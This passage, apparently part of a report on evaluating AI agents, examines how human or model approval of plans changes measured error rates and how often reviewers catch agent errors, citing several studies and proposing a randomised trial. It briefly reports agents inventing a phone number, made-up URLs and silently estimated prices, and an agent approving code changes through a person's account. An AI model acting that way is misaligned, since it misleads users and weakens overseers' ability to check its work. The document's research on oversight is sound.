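Case studies are more useful as a group if each report states what was being tested. Anthropic's C compiler experiment divided observers partly because its purpose was unclear. It was impressive as a test of whether agents could work productively for a long time, but much less impressive as a test of whether they could produce software people would want to use.

A series of cases also needs a record of every attempt, including dry runs and abandoned ones, with the model, harness and cost. For each intervention, the record should include the time, the reason and the exact help given. Restarting a crashed harness gives the agent no information, whereas telling it to reuse its old credentials is a substantial hint. Kapoor and colleagues had to judge which interventions were the agent's fault, and other researchers can question those judgments only if they have these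 details and the transcript.

The most useful addition to a single run is a set of repeat runs in which evaluators change one condition. Backlund and Petersson did this with GPT-4o mini by changing the machine's daily fee from the original $2. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to wait for the next day instead of working. A single run at $2 could not have shown either effect.

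The invented phone number would be a good subject for a similar experiment. Building and submitting the app cost $25, so the $1,000 spent on the original run would pay for about 40 attempts at that part of the task. Evaluators could use a copy of Apple's form and, in half of the runs, warn the agent about asking for help. If the agent invented a number much more often with the warning, that would support the explanation Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Twenty runs in each group would detect only a large difference, which is the kind most worth fixing.

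In the invented report, the two runs with state-tracking failures could be the starting point for such experiments. A developer cannot tell from the 10% failure rate what to fix. Suppose the transcripts showed that in both runs the agent had treated a scheduled change as already complete. The team could restart both runs from just before the mistake, with and without a message confirming whether the change was complete, and count how often the agent repeated the mistake.

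## How supervisor-approved plans change the results

Every run in the invented report began with a plan the supervisor had approved, and the agent never attempted the ten tasks whose plans the supervisor rejected. The error rates therefore measure the agent and supervisor together, on tasks the supervisor helped choose. The same agent working alone could have very different error rates.

### Four ways approval can change a rate

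Supervisor approval can lower an agent's error rate by removing harder tasks, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose an agent loses track of state on 10% of twenty easier tasks and 50% of ten harder ones. If it attempts all thirty, it will lose track on seven on average, or 23%. If the supervisor rejects its plans for the ten harder tasks, it attempts only the easier ones, and the rate falls to 10%.

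A supervisor can also add knowledge. An engineer who corrects a file name in the plan gives the agent a fact it might otherwise have had to guess, much as the CRUX team did when it suggested reusing old credentials. The runs then contain fewer errors, partly because of the engineer's help.

A written plan also leaves the agent with less to work out during the run. The agent can use it as a checklist to see where it is in the task, which directly helps with state tracking. Rakhsha and colleagues' planning aid improved results in their games by giving the agent one subtask at a time. This benefit comes from having the plan, so an agent may get it even if nobody reviews the plan.

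Finally, a supervisor's approval can hide who introduced an error. Suppose the agent writes a plan to sort customers by a "region" field that does not exist, and the supervisor approves it. The plan is now part of the agent's instructions. A reader who compares the run with those instructions may find that the agent followed them faithfully, and so not attribute the invented field to anyone. Evaluators can prevent this by labelling the plan as part of the transcript and recording whether the agent or the supervisor wrote each faulty line.

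The hallucination count should also include rejected plans. If the supervisor rejected six plans because they mentioned files that do not exist, the agent hallucinated on at least six of the thirty tasks, even though readers found no hallucinations in the twenty runs. The team in this example still has all ten rejected plans, and reading them would take much less time than reading one 150-step transcript.

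The supervisor's permissions determine which of these effects occur. A supervisor who can only accept or reject plans selects tasks but adds no knowledge. If the supervisor can also edit plans or return them with comments, they add knowledge and may keep tasks that would otherwise have been excluded. Editing can therefore increase the number of tasks the agent attempts while making each run weaker evidence about the agent itself.

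### Bounds for the plans nobody ran

The agent kept track of state in 18 of its 20 runs, but nobody ran the other ten tasks. Its rate over all thirty would be 60% (18/30) if it lost track on all ten and 93% (28/30) if it kept track on all ten. Running the approved plans again would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from those ten tasks.

The team could narrow the range by assuming that rejected plans would have succeeded no more often than approved ones. At most nine of the ten would then have succeeded, and the upper bound would fall to 90%. This assumption is reasonable if the supervisor rejected plans for being weak, but the supervisor may have rejected some because the work was too expensive or no longer necessary. A better solution is to run the ten rejected plans in a test environment where mistakes do no harm.

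These bounds also assume that the supervisor approved the plans without editing them. Suppose the supervisor edited eight of them and all eight runs succeeded. Without the edits, any of those runs might have failed, so the agent's unassisted rate could be anywhere from 33% to 93%.

These figures cover only the thirty tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, the agent could lose track in anywhere from 0.8% to 59% of cases. That range runs from the lower end of the exact 95% interval for two failures in thirty to the upper end of the interval for twelve in thirty.

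### Atlassian's HULA

A deployment at the software company Atlassian shows how much the choice of denominator matters when people approve plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a GPT-4-based coding agent that Atlassian's engineers used between July and September 2024. HULA read an issue in the company's task tracker, listed the files to change and wrote a plan for each file. The engineer could edit the plan, ask for a new one or approve it. HULA then wrote the code, and the engineer could submit it to colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase.

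| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer raised a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Colleagues merged it | 56 | 59% | 8% |

HULA's 56 merged changes amount to 59% of its pull requests, 13% of approved plans and 8% of issues. A colleague reviewing HULA's pull requests needs the 59% figure, while an engineer deciding whether to try HULA on a new issue needs the 8% figure. If Atlassian had counted only runs with approved plans, as the hypothetical team did, it would have reported 13%.

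Engineers also chose the issues before HULA wrote anything. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* says that the engineer starts by choosing a "simple" work item. Atlassian made HULA available for more than 22,000 issues, so engineers tried it on at most 3% of them. Even the 8% success rate therefore applies only to issues that an engineer thought worth trying.

Approval of a plan was a poor predictor of success. Three-quarters of the issues for which HULA wrote code from an approved plan never led to a recorded pull request. Some engineers may have moved the code to their own branch, which HULA allowed, but a survey suggests that engineers also approved plans they had doubts about. Of 109 engineers who had used HULA to generate code, only 41% agreed that its planned changes matched the issue description, and 36% agreed that the changes matched their own approach.

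The 82% approval rate is also hard to interpret. It combines plans that engineers accepted immediately with plans they had rewritten, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. They counted anyone who did not continue to the next stage as having dropped out, so the 94 unapproved plans include some that engineers rejected and perhaps others they never returned to.

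HULA's evaluation without human feedback doesn't show whether human review raised or lowered its success rate. Working alone, HULA passed all the tests on 31% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which is much higher than 8%. But those problems had longer descriptions and usually required changes to fewer files, and passing tests is different from getting a change merged.

### When users edit the plan

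*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) recruited 248 people online and measured the effect of supervision by varying it while keeping the tasks the same. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, handled six everyday requests in a simulation, such as exchanging currency or setting alarms. It wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, do both or do neither. The table gives the average share of tasks with a correct result.

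| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan used as written | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these averages differed significantly, but editing helped in one task and hurt in another. In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step of its plan, so it carried out only one of them. Every attempt failed without editing, but 10% to 13% succeeded with it, because a few users noticed the fault and split the step. In the alarm task, the original plan was perfect and users made it worse. The success rate was 89% to 95% when the agent used its own plan and 75% to 82% when users could change it.

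In a third task, plan review could not catch the agent's errors because they occurred while it was carrying out the plan. The agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. It succeeded at most 6% of the time when it acted alone. When users checked each action, the rate rose to 22% or 23%, whether or not they could edit the plan.

The agent's plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three, and He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Their figures imply that participants who saw the original plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the correct ones. If these participants had been supervisors who could reject plans, they would have removed some tasks without raising the share of correct plans among the rest.

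A supervisor who judged plans more accurately would have changed the results more. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 after any edits. The agent succeeded on 1.8% of tasks with a plan rated 1 or 2, 59% with a plan rated 3 or 4, and about 67% with a plan rated 5. It succeeded on 52% of all tasks, so a supervisor who approved only plans rated 5 would have raised the reported success rate by about 15 percentage points without improving the agent's performance on any task.

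Even so, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In about half of these, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action for some step. An approved plan, even a top-rated one, is therefore weak evidence that the run will succeed.

### What a good plan does not fix

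Newer models also fail even when given good plans. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents human-written subgoals for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. A typical plan had about three subgoals. GPT-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. These are small models. GPT-5-nano judged all the results, including its own, so the exact figures are uncertain.

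Many of the failures were the kinds of errors the hypothetical team was looking for. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and the agent often repeated an action that had already failed. Of the web addresses it jumped to directly, 32% led nowhere. A supervisor could not have found these addresses in the plan, because the agent made them up only when it got stuck. Similarly, models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test lost track of the total even though the task supplied every step.

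Aghzal and colleagues also let agents revise their own plans once after a failed attempt. Success rose substantially, although the revised plans resembled the human ones less. A plan approved before the run reflects what the agent and supervisor knew at that point. Holding the agent to that plan may make it miss a better route, but letting the agent change the plan means the supervisor hasn't approved what it eventually does.

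A more detailed plan can help much more. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) gave agents a task network, which breaks a job into smaller tasks in a fixed order. For a travel booking, the agent first had to learn how the flight search worked, then note a suitable flight, and so on. The harness presented one task at a time, and a second model checked each one before the agent moved on.

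Without a network, GPT-oss-120b did not choose a correct outbound flight for any of 43 travel requests. With a human-written network, it got the outbound flight right for 81.4% of them, both flights for 60.5%, and both flights and the hotel for 39.5%. In a block-stacking task, the same model succeeded about 70% of the time with a human-written network and less than 5% without one on the hardest problems. Networks written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also improved results, though less consistently.

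These gains probably exaggerate the value of good planning. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b often read the same two files over and over until it ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues note that explicitly telling the model to take notes could solve this for some tasks. The network also came with regular checks, and the harness kept track of the agent's place in the list. The study therefore tests planning, checking and state tracking together, whereas the web agents received only a short list of goals. An "approved plan" could resemble either setup, so evaluators should publish the plans along with the error rates.

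### How well people spot errors

A supervisor can remove only the errors they notice. Two 2026 studies tested this by asking people to check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to help. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

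Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An evaluator therefore cannot use a supervisor's confidence to judge whether a review was thorough. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

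The results also depended on who did the checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions performed. Feedback may help, but participants had also had more practice by then.

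*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve participants used a web agent to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, and checked its answers. For six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three of the six noticed. A user could have approved a sensible plan and still received an estimated price, because the agent made the estimate only after its search failed.

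The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They tested it on twelve other people, who each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. According to the published accuracy figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one. Participants often defended these mistakes by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a supervisor would probably judge a plan on the same basis.

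Neither study tested how well people review plans before a run. Plans are shorter than transcripts, so people may read them more carefully, but plans contain no results to check. The catch rates of 39% and 54% therefore don't directly apply to the invented supervisor. Still, they make it unsafe to assume a human supervisor had removed most of the errors.

### Human and model supervisors

A model supervisor can review every plan inexpensively and without fatigue. But if it comes from the same developer as the agent, it may share the agent's factual errors. It also rarely has access to unwritten facts about a company. An evaluation with a human supervisor is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would perform with a model supervisor.

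Google's coding agent Jules can start work without waiting for a person to approve its plan. Since January 2026, a second agent has criticised and refined such plans before work starts. In *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, the best-known product figure for a model supervisor. The critic revises plans instead of approving or rejecting them, so the reduction does not come merely from rejecting hard tasks.

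Google gives neither the original failure rate nor the number of tasks. If 9.5% is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to 18.1%. A trial would need about 6,700 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A company with many users could easily run a trial that large, but Google does not say in its announcement how it made the comparison.

Records do not always show whether a person or a model gave approval. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined code changes at a financial technology start-up where Manji was the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve every change. After it began enforcing the rule in October 2026, people and their agents merged 263 changes. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on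 Manji's decision and sometimes making its own, and Manji kept no record of which. These were approvals of finished code, but a log of approved plans could have the same problem.

The agent may also do something other than what the supervisor approved. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a classification of six ways a harness can cause this. Evaluators should therefore save the exact text the supervisor approved, who or what approved it, and the version the harness gave the agent.

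### A randomised trial

To measure how much approval changes the results, the invented team could randomly assign new tasks to no review, approval only, or approval with edits. The agent would write a plan for every task before the assignment, so any differences between the groups' first drafts would be due to chance. Without review, the agent would carry out its own plan. With approval only, the supervisor could accept or reject the plan but not change it. With approval and edits, the supervisor could also rewrite the plan.

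The team would then count every assigned task, including those whose plans the supervisor rejected. Otherwise, the supervisor's choices would undo the random assignment. These made-up results show why:

| | No review | Approval only | Approval with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks assigned | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks run | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Runs that lost track of state | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Error rate among runs | 20% | 13% | 11% |
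| Tasks run without losing track | 80 | 61 | 80 |

Approval alone gives an error rate among runs almost as low as approval with edits. But it prevents about 11 errors by stopping 30 runs, about 19 of which would have gone well. Approval with edits prevents about as many errors and still leaves 80 good runs. A company that can easily do the rejected tasks by hand might accept approval alone, but one that bought the agent to save work probably would not.

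The team can measure selection more directly by asking the supervisor for a verdict on the no-review group's plans and running all of them regardless. If the agent loses track equally often on plans the supervisor approved and plans they rejected, the supervisor's approval is not selecting plans the agent tracks better. The supervisor should not know which verdicts decide whether a plan runs, or they may take less care over the others. For the same reason, the people who read the transcripts should not know which group a run came from.

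Several supervisors should take part because catch rates vary widely between people. The team should also record how long each review takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a study of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

The trial would need about 200 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of tasks with an error, according to the formula for comparing two agents. Thirty tasks, or ten per group, would be far too few. The trial also would not measure the benefit of planning in advance, because all three groups start with a written plan. That would require a fourth group in which the agent starts without one.

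### When the supervised rate is the right one

For many companies, the agent's unassisted error rate is not the one worth knowing, though much of this assumes it is. If an engineer will approve every plan in practice, an evaluation without an engineer measures a product that nobody will use, and it may exaggerate the danger. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

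This is a good argument for reporting the supervised rate, and the invented report is more useful to such a company than it first appears. The company would never run the ten rejected plans, so it does not need to guess what would have happened with them. It can expect roughly 10% of its runs to lose track of state, though the margin of error is wide with only twenty runs. It can also expect about 60% of its tasks to end in a run that keeps track, so it needs people to handle the rest.

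The supervised rate is not a reliable way to compare two models, since one may have had a stricter supervisor. It also doesn't measure how the agent would behave if the company later let it approve its own plans, or if a customer approved every plan.

Even with the same rules, supervision may be weaker in daily use than in an evaluation. The invented supervisor had thirty plans to review and presumably knew that the results would be published. An engineer who sees thirty plans a week, most of them fine, may stop reading closely. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.
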